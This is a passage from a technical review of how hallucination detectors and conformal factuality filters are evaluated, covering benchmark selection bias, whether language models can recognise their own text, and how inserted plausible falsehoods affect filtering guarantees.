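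MedHallu also counts true but incomplete answers as hallucinations. The paper's example is "Penicillin kills bacteria", in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. With Qwen2.5-7B as the detector, Pandit and colleagues found that incomplete answers were the hardest type of error to detect, at 54%, and fabricated evidence the easiest, at 77%. They conclude that models struggle with partial information. But some of the detector's misses may be correct judgements that a statement is true. It is hard to tell how many, because the incomplete answer they print from the dataset does contradict the correct answer. It says that vision loss from a lazy eye is permanent unless treated in childhood.

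Even a few mislabelled claims can distort the result for a good verifier. Suppose a verifier accepts 2% of false claims and 90% of true ones, and 5% of the manufactured falsehoods are actually true. Its measured false acceptance rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 90%, or 6.4%, more than three times the real rate.

Selecting for difficulty raises the share of true claims mislabelled as false. Suppose a model writes 100 claims meant to be false, but 5 are true, and the researchers keep only those that a checking model accepts. If the checking model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, they keep about 4.5 true claims and 19 false ones. The mislabelled share rises from 5% to 19%. A better checking model would raise it further by rejecting more of the false claims. A test that keeps only claims that fool a strong model therefore needs an independent check that those claims are false.

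### When one detector chooses the test

Selection also makes comparisons between detectors unfair. Suppose detectors A and B each accept 20% of false claims and make their mistakes independently. If researchers keep only the false claims that A accepts, A's false acceptance rate on the resulting test is 100%, while B's is still 20%, even though the two detectors are equally good. If A and B tend to make the same mistakes, B's rate rises too. A detector built on the same underlying model as A could therefore score much worse than an unrelated one of the same quality.

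*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined adversarial filtering, in which researchers remove the test questions that a chosen model, the adversary, gets right. On two datasets about entailment, filtering with the strongest adversaries left all the models with accuracy between 35% and 45%, so close that a few more right or wrong answers could change the ranking. On two datasets about everyday reasoning, stronger models still tended to score higher, but their exact order depended on which adversary was used. According to the study, the filtered test can also be unfairly hard for a model built on the same pretrained model as the adversary.

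MedHallu's scores show signs of the same effect. Without the passage, the F1 scores of the three checking models fell by 0.33 to 0.35 between easy and hard answers, while those of the other seven general-purpose models fell by 0.11 to 0.31. This isn't conclusive, because one medical model not used in the selection also fell by 0.34, and a detector that is already close to guessing can't fall much further. The checking models' scores didn't fall further partly because the models chose between two answers when grading but judged a single answer in the test.

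Pandit and colleagues repeated the procedure on the 1,000 expert-annotated questions with different checking models, including Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been checkers in the main test. With the same model writing the false answers, the overall F1 scores of these two were 0.07 and 0.04 lower than in the main test, while Qwen2.5-14B's hardly changed. This pattern would be expected if selection made the false answers harder for the models used as checkers, but the two models' scores varied by about as much between repeated runs.

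Selecting summaries on which detectors disagree, as FaithBench does, spreads the disadvantage across several detectors but limits their average accuracy. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, either two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on such summaries must lie between 40% and 60%, however good they are on everything else. The five detectors used to select FaithBench's summaries had an average balanced accuracy of 51%. The other seven averaged 54%, and several of those were closely related to the five. Bao and colleagues warn that the rankings on these difficult summaries may not hold for summaries in general.

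## What does a self-recognition check establish?

Chen and colleagues keep a manufactured falsehood only if the model classifies it as a claim the model could have produced itself. They want falsehoods convincing enough to pass as the model's own output, and they conclude that the procedure makes their inserted claims realistic.

The check's prompt measures something other than self-recognition, and direct tests suggest that models are mostly bad at telling their own text from another model's. If the check worked as described, it could replace collecting natural errors and would take less work.

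### Yes to Sydney, no to Paris

The checker reads the reference, the question and the claim, then decides whether the claim sounds like "something you (an LLM) would plausibly say" and "potentially hallucinate". The words in brackets widen the question from this model to language models in general. The checker should answer "true" if the claim is "plausibly hallucinated" and "false" if it isn't.

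The prompt includes two worked examples. In the first, the reference gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, the claim gives Sydney, and the prescribed answer is "true". In the second, the reference and the claim both give Paris as the capital of France, and the prescribed answer is "false" because the reference supports the claim.

Any language model asked for the capital of France would almost certainly write "Paris", so the second answer in a test of authorship should also be "true". The table adds a third, invented claim to the two examples.

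| Claim | Would a model write it? | Answer under the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Almost certainly | false |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | Occasionally, by mistake | true |
| Mozart is the capital of Australia | Practically never | false, presumably |

A checker that follows the examples must identify a claim as wrong before accepting it. If it classified the Sydney claim as true, it would answer "false" and the researchers would discard the claim. Passing therefore shows that the checker classified the claim as a plausible error, not as true. Chen and colleagues call the checker the "confusee", but a confused checker would reject the claim. MedHallu's rule is close to the opposite, since a false answer passes there when a checking model chooses it over the correct one.

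The check also gives some protection against true claims being labelled false, because a rewritten claim that the reference still supports should fail. It doesn't help with true claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts.

Recognising its own writing wouldn't help the checker sort these claims anyway. The model gpt-5-nano writes the falsehoods and apparently also checks them, although Chen and colleagues call the checker only "the LLM". If so, the checker wrote every candidate, including the ones it rejects, and a model with perfect self-recognition would accept them all.

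The prompt for writing falsehoods uses the same Sydney example, so some claims may pass only because the writer and the checker were both given it.

### Whose errors are these?

The scorers in this experiment included entailment models and three language models other than gpt-5-nano (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B). gpt-5-nano's judgment that a language model might make an error is at best weak evidence that Qwen3-4B would make it. The inserted falsehoods can still be a hard test, but they don't show how well a scorer handles its own mistakes.

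Chen and colleagues also put the reference in the prompt and tell models to use nothing else in their answers. A model whose reference gives Canberra as Australia's capital will rarely write "Sydney". A common misconception explains why a person, or a model answering from memory, might get this wrong, but it is a poor guide to the errors of a model that has the answer in its prompt. A more direct way to find out whether a model makes a certain error is to have it answer the question many times and count how often the error appears.

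Regardless of the self-recognition check's result, the inserted falsehoods probably resemble the true claims around them in style, because gpt-5-nano words both. In this study, it writes the falsehoods and also splits each answer into claims, whichever model wrote the answer.

### Picking one's own answer from several

Direct tests of self-recognition use texts whose author the researchers know. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov et al., 2024) based its test on the security questions companies use to verify customers' identities. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, each wrote 500 questions whose answers were meant to help the model recognise itself. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without being told the purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker. They then showed each model two, three or five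 answers to a question and asked it to pick its own.

To compare results across different numbers of answers, the researchers assumed that a model gives every answer a score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score for the model's own answer has mean $X$ instead. With two answers, the probability of picking the right one is

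$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $X$ is 0, the model is guessing. On this assumption, being right 40% of the time with five answers is equivalent to being right about 69% of the time with two.

Some models did better than guessing, but others did much worse, which shouldn't happen if they couldn't tell the answers apart. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude 3 Opus's only 30% of the time. Apart from GPT-4, the models' choices roughly followed public rankings of model quality. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, instead of which one they had written, the pattern was much the same. They concluded that the models were picking the best answer, whoever wrote it.

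For a few questions, some models recognised their own answers more than 90% of the time. Those answers often had a distinctive opening, an unusual format or a refusal. Splitting an answer into claims removes these clues.

The order of the answers also affected which one a model chose. Claude 3 Opus favoured the last answer and Llama 3 8B favoured the first, and such biases grew stronger as the answers got longer. The researchers therefore showed the answers in many different orders. If they had always put a model's own answer first, Llama 3 8B would have looked very good at recognising itself.

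Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found another misleading clue. They showed this small chat model pairs of summaries or continuations from four datasets, one written by the model and the other by a person or another model, and asked which was its own. The model identified its own text more often than chance on all four datasets when the other text was by a person, and on three when it was by another model.

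However, the chat model's own texts were often longer, and it was using length as a clue. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the model could still distinguish its writing from a person's, but it lost most or all of its ability to distinguish its writing from that of other chat models. The base model, the version before chat training, also used the difference in length, but it attributed the longer texts to someone else. A model can evidently detect a consistent difference between two kinds of text without being able to identify which kind is its own.

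### Judging one text at a time

In a second experiment in the same study, Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model one text and asked whether the model had written it, which is closer to checking a single claim. When distinguishing its own text from human writing, the chat model scored 57%, 61%, 52% and 66% on the four datasets, and the 52% was not significantly better than chance. The base model scored between 48% and 51%.

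These scores still rest on comparisons between two texts. The researchers counted the model as correct if it gave "yes" a higher probability after its own text than after the human one. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 30% after its own text and 20% after the human text would be counted as correct, although it would most likely answer "no" both times.

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used the models' actual answers. Ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, including creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length.

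Since only a tenth of the texts were its own, a model could get 90% right by always answering "no". On average, the models got 82% right on the short texts and 72% on the long ones, and none did better than 90%. Accuracy is a poor measure here, so the researchers also calculated F1. No model's F1 reached 30%, and always answering "yes" would have scored 18%.

In a second task, the models chose the author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Only four of the ten ever named themselves as the author of a 500-word text, and only five ever did so for a 100-word text. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but were named as the author in 94% of answers for the short texts and 98% for the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only for the 10% of texts it had written.

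The reasoning some models wrote before answering suggests that inability wasn't the only problem. GPT-5 once leaned towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty seemed a bad idea. Another time it concluded that "gpt-5" couldn't be a real model because it hadn't been released yet. It also attributed a text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", but the text was by Gemini, which used the phrase far more often than Claude did. The models seem to have associated good writing with famous names, which would hide any weaker ability to recognise their own style.

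Bai and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship. A yes-or-no answer depends on both whether a model can recognize its own text and whether it tends to claim authorship. Comparing the probabilities of "yes", as Ackerman and Panickssery did, partly separates these two factors.

### Stronger signs of recognition

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports the best result on short texts. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read one-sentence summaries of news articles, one at a time, and answered "Me" or "Someone else". It gave "Me" an average probability of 0.85 for 20 of its own summaries and 0.16 for 20 written by people. On this small sample, it was right 90% of the time.

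However, the model was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries. It also failed to recognize some of its own. When G. told it to write summaries as a pirate and later showed it those summaries without the instruction, the probability of "Me" was 0.05, compared with 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian.

G. calls this ability Assistant-recognition, after the helpful character that chat training gives a model. Across 22 characters, the more the model's uncertainty while reading a character's texts exceeded what it would have been in character, the fewer of those texts it identified as its own (a correlation of −0.81). Identifying a text as its own seems to mean something like "this sounds like the way I normally write". A false claim in that style would therefore probably pass the check, even if the model would never make that error.

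Researchers can also change the model's answer without changing the text. G. altered the model's internal activations on the instructions that came before the summary, which raised the probability of "Me" for human summaries from 0.16 to 0.71. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama3-8b-Instruct's activations that made the model claim or deny writing nearly every text, whoever wrote it.

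A model's activations may also contain information about authorship that its answers don't reflect. In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested self-recognition on single texts in three open models with about 8 billion parameters. The models' average accuracies were 39%, 49% and 49%. The researchers then built a classifier from each model's final-layer activations on texts with known authors. For each new text, the classifier predicted who had written it, and the researchers edited the activations so that the model would give the matching answer.

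This raised the averages to 83%, 66% and 88%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 99.5% when the other texts were by people, but 66% when they were by Llama. But a classifier trained on labelled examples makes the decision in this method. The results show that the activations differ between authors, not that a model can use the difference without help.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studies a related ability, recognising one's own output during a conversation. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and the model then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional.

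Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable. They also wouldn't help Chen and colleagues' checker, because it receives each claim in a new prompt, without the activations from writing it.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whose text the model has to distinguish from its own. Human text is fairly easy to rule out because people write differently from chat models, but chat models go through similar training and write more like each other. After the researchers equalised the lengths, Llama3-8b-Instruct could still recognise human writing but not other chat models' writing, and Zhou and colleagues' classifier shows the same gap. Bai and colleagues used only text from chat models, so they tested the harder task. That task is the relevant one for Chen and colleagues, because their question is whether a falsehood resembles one particular model's output.

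The result also depends on the form of the question. When a model is asked which of two texts it wrote, it can answer correctly by picking the longer or better one, so a strong model that always picks the better text will appear to recognise itself. When it is shown a single text, it has nothing to compare, and the result depends on how readily it answers "yes". Picking the author from a list is harder still, because the model also needs information about its own name and how the other models write.

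Text length explains less than one might expect. Bai and colleagues' models did worse on the longer texts, even though more text should give more clues, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from mostly answering "no" to mostly answering "yes". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could distinguish its own writing from human writing with just a single sentence.

A claim such as "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887" is harder to attribute than any of these texts. Even in a one-sentence summary, the writer chooses what to include and how to word it. An isolated claim contains one fact in its plainest form, and nearly any model or person would word it the same way. None of these experiments tested whether a model can recognise its own writing in such a claim, and it is hard to see how a model could.

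Even if a model doesn't recognise its wrong answers as its own, it may still be lenient towards them. Bai and colleagues suspect that models favour their own text because its style is familiar, which doesn't require identifying the author.

### What a better check would need

A pass tells us little unless we know what else would pass. Suppose half of the falsehoods that a model writes are realistic, meaning that they resemble errors models really make. If the checker passes a share $s$ of the realistic ones and a share $u$ of the unrealistic ones, and every failure leads to a fresh attempt, the share of realistic claims in the final test is

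$$\frac{s}{s+u}$$

With $s$ = 90% and $u$ = 20%, the share rises from 50% to 82%. With $s$ = 95% and $u$ = 90%, it rises only to 51%. In both cases every claim in the test has passed the check, because the model keeps writing claims until one passes. Chen and colleagues report no pass rates, so either case is possible.

Researchers could test whether the checker is responding to plausible errors or recognising its own writing by giving it other kinds of claim as controls and recording how many pass on the first attempt. The table shows the results to expect in each case.

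| Claims shown to the checker | Pass rate if it spots plausible errors | Pass rate if it recognises its own writing |
|---|---|---|
| Its own plausible falsehoods | High | High |
| Its own true claims | Low | High |
| Another model's plausible falsehoods | High | Low |
| Its own implausible falsehoods | Low | High |

Chen and colleagues' procedure is meant to produce only the kind of claim in the first row, which can't be used to tell the two explanations apart. A test can separate them by using true claims and another model's falsehoods. The true claims should come from the checker's own answers, and all the claims should have similar lengths and formats, or the checker could sort them by appearance.

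The prompt would also have to change. With the Paris example in place, even a model that recognised its own writing perfectly would follow the instructions and reject true claims it had written. To test recognition, the prompt should request only a judgement of who wrote the claim. If the goal is to imitate a particular model's errors, that model should do the checking.

The groups also need to be fairly large. With 100 claims in each, the difference between pass rates of 90% and 80% would barely be statistically significant.

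## What happens to conformal filtering when plausible falsehoods are inserted?

Conformal filtering's guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues broke this condition in one test by calibrating the filter on a different model's answers, and in another by replacing true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods. In both tests, empirical factuality (the share of filtered answers with no false claims) could fall below the target. Adding falsehoods to the calibration answers as well raised it again, but the filter then deleted everything in many answers.

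The researchers conclude that their scorers "cannot distinguish" the inserted falsehoods from true claims. They may be right, but their results don't establish this, because even a fairly accurate scorer would produce similar ones.

### The questions and their references

Chen and colleagues used three sets of questions. The first contains requests for one-paragraph biographies of 601 people, with each person's Wikipedia article as the reference. The second is MATH, a collection of 12,446 competition problems, of which most experiments used 1,050. The third is Natural Questions, from which they mostly used 1,000 search queries. Each query comes with a short correct answer and a long passage, which served as the reference.

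Competition problems have no reference text, so gpt-5-nano wrote one for each problem. Each text listed the definitions, theorems and formulas needed to solve the problem, but not the solution.

The researchers assume that search always succeeds, so every reference contains the answer or enough information to work it out. This lets them study filtering separately from search, but a real system will sometimes retrieve the wrong document.

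References improved the answers from every model family tested. On 198 lesser-known people, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, did about as well with the reference as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The measure was sufficient correctness, the share of answers that gpt-5-nano judged to contain enough correct information to answer the question.

### Four ways to score a claim

Three of the four scorers use entailment models. The document-level scorer compares a claim with the whole reference. The other two compare it with each of the reference's sentences and combine the results. "Average entailment" takes the mean over all sentences that support or contradict the claim. "Conservative entailment" counts the claim as contradicted if any sentence contradicts it, and otherwise as supported only if at least one sentence supports it.

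Both sentence-level scorers should give a low score to the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887. In the two-sentence reference from earlier, one sentence contradicts the claim by giving 1889, and the other, about the tower's design, has no bearing on it. The conservative rule can be very strict on a long reference. If an entailment model wrongly finds a contradiction in 1% of sentences, and these errors are independent, the rule would reject about 63% of true claims when the article has 100 sentences.

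The fourth scorer, which Chen and colleagues call model confidence, is a language model that rates each claim. They compared 16 versions of its prompt. Asking for a number from 0 to 1 worked better than asking for "true" or "false", and averaging five responses also helped. Step-by-step reasoning and quoting the supporting evidence made no consistent difference.

Numerical scores have an advantage because they let a conformal filter be slightly stricter. With only two possible scores, the filter can either keep every claim marked "true" or delete everything.

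Including the reference in the scorer's prompt let the filter keep more true claims, but using a larger model as the scorer often didn't. Larger Llama models were better scorers than smaller ones, but Qwen3-0.6B sometimes beat larger Qwen3 models, and SmolLM2 showed no clear pattern.

### Results without inserted falsehoods

On biographies, the document-level entailment scorer matched or beat model confidence, but at high factuality targets the filter deleted most of the true claims whichever scorer it used. On mathematics, model confidence kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty, with similar empirical factuality.

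The references probably explain much of this difference. A Wikipedia article often states a biographical fact directly, so an entailment model only has to match the claim to the text. A list of theorems doesn't state that a particular sum equals 42. The language model is prompted to do the necessary calculations, but a small entailment classifier can't do them.

Entailment also took much less computation. Chen and colleagues say that the document-level scorer needs less than a hundredth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, but their estimates show a smaller difference. For 2,000 tokens, they estimate $4.9 \times 10^{11}$ operations for the entailment model and $1.44 \times 10^{13}$ for gpt-oss-20b, about 29 times as many. Qwen3-8B needs about 67 times as many as the entailment model. The ratio for gpt-oss-20b does exceed 100 if it rates every claim five times and the ratings are averaged.

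A filtered answer can also lack necessary information because the original answer lacked it. To separate this from information lost in filtering, the researchers divide the number of filtered answers that are still sufficient by the number that were sufficient before filtering. If 60 of 100 original answers were sufficient and 45 still are, the result is 75%, while plain sufficient correctness is 45%. The adjusted figure can never be lower than the plain one, so the paper's finding that it "matches or exceeds" plain sufficient correctness is true by definition. The gap between them was wider on mathematics and Natural Questions than on biographies, so more of the original answers to those questions were insufficient.

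### Calibrating on another model's answers

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of calibrating on a different model's output. They had small open models write the test answers and compared two calibration sets of about the same size. One came from the same open model's answers to 50 questions. The other was GPT-4 output that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand for their 2024 paper.

With the GPT-4 calibration set, empirical factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics. When Qwen3-4B wrote and scored the answers, some entailment scorers still met the target, but the filter kept far fewer true claims. With Llama-3.2-3B, the entailment scorers also missed the target.

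A mismatched calibration set can make the filter too strict or too lenient. GPT-4 wrote its biographies from memory, and about 70% of them contained false claims. A threshold based on those biographies could easily be too strict for answers written with the Wikipedia article in the prompt. On mathematics, about three quarters of GPT-4's answers had no false claims, so the threshold may have been too low for a much smaller model's answers. These explanations would fit the results, but the researchers didn't test them.

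The experiments differ in more than the model tested. People labelled GPT-4's claims, while gpt-5-nano labelled those in the new experiments. The experiments also used different models to split answers into claims. Some of the drop may therefore come from different standards for what counts as a claim or as true.

With only 50 calibration questions and a 90% target, chance alone makes a filter's true success rate vary between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

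The researchers recommend calibrating with the same generator and scorer that the finished system will use. Operators would therefore need to label a new calibration set whenever either model changes.

### Replacing true claims with falsehoods

In their main stress test, Chen and colleagues replaced 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with falsehoods written by gpt-5-nano that had passed the plausibility check. They did not change the calibration answers.

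Empirical factuality dropped sharply as the proportion of falsehoods rose, on all three sets of questions and with all three language models tested (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-1.7B). On mathematics, it fell quickly even when only 10% of the true claims were replaced. The researchers attribute this to small changes in numbers. They present the results as graphs, without a table of values.

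Setting a very high target raised the success rate again, but the filter also removed many true claims. A user who wants 80% of answers to be free of falsehoods could set the target to 95%, for example, but would have to guess how far above 80% to set it.

The researchers then put falsehoods into the calibration answers too. They kept the proportion in the test answers at 25% and tried three proportions in the calibration answers:

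| Falsehoods in calibration answers | Falsehoods in test answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | Success rate still well below the target |
| 25% | 25% | Success rate back at the target, but many more empty outputs |
| 50% | 25% | Target met, with even stricter filtering |

The second row matches the theory's prediction because the calibration and test answers are exchangeable again. However, the filter needs a higher threshold, and more of its outputs are empty. This increase was largest on mathematics, and outputs were also often empty on Natural Questions.

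Outside an experiment, nobody knows what proportion of falsehoods to add. Adding too few voids the guarantee, and adding too many makes the filter delete more true claims than necessary.

### Can the scorers tell the difference?

An answer counts as a failure if even one false claim survives, so the success rate depends heavily on how many falsehoods the answer contains. The table shows how often filtering would remove every inserted falsehood from an answer in which some of 20 true claims have been replaced with false ones, assuming errors are independent.

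| Share of falsehoods rejected | 2 inserted (10%) | 5 inserted (25%) | 10 inserted (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A scorer that rejects 90% of falsehoods can clearly distinguish many of them from true claims, unless it rejects nearly everything. Yet with 10 falsehoods inserted into each output, only 35% of its filtered outputs would be free of them. Empirical factuality can therefore drop steeply even when the scorer is good.

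Inserting falsehoods can lower the filter's success rate even if they are no more plausible than the original ones. Suppose that every original answer contains one false claim, and that the filter removes each false claim independently 90% of the time. Adding five more false claims that are just as easy to detect would reduce the success rate from 90% to 53%, because the filter would have to catch all six. Chen and colleagues could have separated the effect of plausibility from the effect of quantity by inserting the same number of crude falsehoods, such as answers to unrelated questions, but they don't report such a test.

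The empty outputs are better evidence for their conclusion, but they also have several possible causes. For example, adding falsehoods raises the threshold even if the scorer stays the same, because the highest score among five false claims tends to be higher than the score of a single false claim.

The size of this effect depends on how well the scorer ranks claims. The next table assumes 20 claims per answer, a 90% target and a large calibration set. It also assumes that scores are independent and follow one normal distribution for true claims and another with the same spread for false claims.

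| AUROC of the scorer | True claims kept, 1 false claim per answer | True claims kept, 5 false claims per answer | Empty outputs, 5 false claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 10% | 2% | 66% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 10% | 19% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 41% | under 0.1% |

With five falsehoods per answer, even a scorer with an AUROC of 0.90 would keep only 41% of the true claims. But it would almost never leave an output empty, because at least one of the 15 true claims would nearly always score above the threshold. If real scores behaved this way, a large share of empty outputs would indicate that the scorer was not much better than chance.

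Real scores may behave differently. The prompt for model confidence tells the model to give 1.0 to any claim that the reference states or implies, so many claims probably tie at the top. Suppose a scorer gives 1.0 to every true claim and to 5% of false ones, and lower scores to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.975, counting ties as half. With five falsehoods per answer, about 23% of calibration answers would contain a false claim scored 1.0. That exceeds the 10% that a 90% target allows, so the threshold would be 1.0. The filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, so it would delete every claim in every answer.

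Breaking the ties at random would let this filter keep about 42% of the true claims. Averaging five responses also reduces ties, although a falsehood that scores 1.0 all five times still ties with the true claims. Entailment models return finer-grained probabilities, so ties should affect them less.

Scores can also vary from one question to another. Suppose a scorer gives true claims 0.9 and false claims 0.8 in one biography, but 0.6 and 0.5 in another. It ranks the claims perfectly within each biography, but a threshold high enough to remove the falsehoods from the first would remove every claim from the second. Answers with few claims are also more likely to lose all of them, so the same scorer could leave more outputs empty on short answers than on long biographies.

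Inserted claims wrongly labelled false could also lower the success rate. If the reference supports 2% of the inserted claims, even a perfect scorer would fail on 18% of answers with 10 insertions.

For inserted falsehoods, Chen and colleagues report only empirical factuality, the share of true claims kept and the non-empty rate, although they use the false acceptance rate in their comparison of scorers. Testing whether the scorers can recognise inserted falsehoods would require both error rates at the same threshold, and separate AUROCs for inserted falsehoods and the model's own errors. Calculating the AUROC within each answer as well as over all answers would show whether differences between questions are part of the problem.

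A 2025 workshop version of the study, *On the Scoring Functions for RAG-based Conformal Factuality*, compared the false acceptance rates of three scorers after falsehoods were inserted: model confidence with the reference, model confidence without it, and entailment. Entailment accepted the fewest falsehoods. Model confidence with the reference generally kept more true claims and was more robust overall.

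These two findings are compatible because a scorer can let fewer falsehoods through just by deleting more claims. A filter that deletes everything has a false acceptance rate of zero. In the 2026 study, the entailment scorers that withstood the change of calibration set also kept far fewer true claims. But the workshop result counts against the strongest reading of "cannot distinguish", which is that no scorer can recognise any of the falsehoods. If that were true, the scorers would differ only in how much they deleted, and model confidence would have had no real advantage in robustness.

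### Who decides which claims are false?

The guarantee also depends on correct labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists correct annotation as an assumption alongside exchangeability. Chen and colleagues used gpt-5-nano as the annotator in their experiments. It agreed with two graduate students on 76.5% and 77.0% of 200 claims, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%.

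These three figures imply that all three labellers agreed on about 63% of the claims, because with two possible labels, either all three agree on a claim or exactly one pair does. When the students agreed with each other, gpt-5-nano therefore agreed with them about 87% of the time. This supports the view that it labels about as well as a student, although with 200 claims, differences of 3 or 4 percentage points could be due to chance.

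But percentages like these can overstate how far the labellers' judgements match, because two people will often agree by chance if most claims are true. Two labellers who each marked 84% of the claims "true" at random would agree on 73% of them. Chen and colleagues don't report how many claims received each label, so we can't correct for chance agreement.

Labeling errors are hard to notice in the results because gpt-5-nano labels both the calibration and test answers. If it consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the filter can meet its target exactly while letting all those claims through. If a careful reader would reject 2% of the claims that gpt-5-nano accepts, only about 74% of outputs with 15 accepted claims would be free of false claims by that reader's judgment.

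The 200 claims all came from the biographies, so the students didn't label any answers from Natural Questions or any mathematical steps, where a judge would have to check calculations. The agreement figures also don't show how many of the inserted falsehoods were actually false.

### Adapting the threshold to new questions

Some newer methods try to preserve the guarantee when calibration and test answers differ. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoFact*, deal with questions that change over time, as when a new topic suddenly becomes popular. Their method gives more weight to calibration answers that resemble the new ones. The weight is an estimate of the density ratio, which says how much more common a kind of question and answer is now than it was during calibration:

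$$r_t(Z) = \frac{D_t(Z)}{D_0(Z)}$$

Here $Z$ is a question with its answer and the answer's claims, $D_0$ is the distribution during calibration, and $D_t$ is the distribution at time $t$.

The nine calibration answers from earlier show how the weights change the threshold. Their candidate thresholds were 0, 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, and the filter for an 80% target used 0.70. Suppose the last three answers are about obscure people, and questions about obscure people become twice as common relative to other questions. Those three answers get a weight of 2, and the other six keep a weight of 1.

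A new question about an obscure person also has a weight of 2, which brings the total to 14. Its candidate threshold is unknown, so the method cautiously sets it to infinity. The answers with candidate thresholds up to 0.70 have a combined weight of 10, or 71% of the total, which is below 80%. Including the answer at 0.90 raises this to 86%, so the new threshold is 0.90. The filter becomes stricter because hard questions have become more common.

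In practice, the density ratios are unknown and keep changing. Hu and colleagues estimate them with several small models, some using only recent questions and others using a longer history. They combine the models' estimates, giving more influence to models that have performed well. The method needs labels for the calibration answers but not for new ones.

The researchers tested the method with a 90% target on medical questions and biographies. They simulated shifts in the mix of questions and people by gradually or abruptly favouring medical questions with longer answers, or people whose Wikipedia articles get fewer views. The table gives the ranges over four patterns of change. "Claims kept" includes true and false claims.

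| Method | Medical answers with no false claims | Medical claims kept | Biographies with no false claims | Biographical claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold (Mohri and Hashimoto) | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Threshold based on question features (Cherian and colleagues) | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| Weighted calibration answers (*CoFact*) | 89–90% | 71–72% | about 90% | 75% |

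*CoFact* came closest to the target in every test, although the single threshold missed it by only about 2 percentage points on biographies. The shares of claims kept are surprisingly high, given that a single threshold kept only 2% of biographical claims in Noh and colleagues' test, even with a target of 80%. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues used code from Cherian and colleagues, who had counted biographies with up to three false claims as successes. But the *CoFact* paper defines success as having no false claims, so it's unclear whether this explains the difference.

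The researchers also used 1,450 questions from real chatbot conversations, in the order users had asked them. They calibrated on the first half and tested on the second. *CoFact* fell short of the target over the first 50 questions and got close to it after about 150, while the single threshold stayed below it. The theoretical guarantee concerns the average over a long series of questions, so the success rate can fall below the target for a while.

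### Would this work for inserted falsehoods?

The theory behind *CoFact* assumes that the relationship between an answer and its labels stays the same, so an answer identical to an earlier one should have the same chance of containing false claims. It also assumes that the density ratio has an upper limit. Answers of a kind that never occurred during calibration would break this assumption, because the calibration data would contain no similar answers to give more weight to.

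Taken literally, the first assumption can still hold when falsehoods are inserted. The claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 is false whether a model wrote it by mistake or a researcher inserted it. But the second assumption fails if the calibration answers contained no plausible falsehoods like this one.

Even if the calibration answers contain a few near misses, the method has to detect that such answers have become more common. It does this by comparing numerical representations of the questions and answers. Two biographies of Eiffel that differ only in one digit of a date are likely to have almost the same representation, so they would get almost the same weight. The threshold would hardly change, and false claims would survive much as they did in Chen and colleagues' test. The method assumes that the rate of false claims among answers with similar representations stays the same,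 but inserting falsehoods raises it.

Hu and colleagues don't test inserted falsehoods. They only simulate changes in how often existing questions come up, and keep the answers and labels the same. Reweighting can help if falsehoods become more common because users ask about more obscure people, since the method can detect the change in questions. It can't be expected to help if the questions stay the same but the answers become less accurate, for instance after a change of model.

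Their paper also compares *CoFact* with adaptive conformal inference, an older method that makes the filter stricter after an output with a false claim and slightly more lenient after one without. This could work for inserted falsehoods, since the adjustment doesn't depend on what caused the error. But someone has to check each output for false claims soon after the filter produces it, which would make an automatic verifier much less useful. The results also depend on how much the method adjusts the filter after each output. With the setting that the method's inventors recommend, 97–98% of the filtered medical answers had no false claims, well above the 90% target, but the filter kept only 19–27% of the claims.

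## Does a model miss its own errors more often than another model's?

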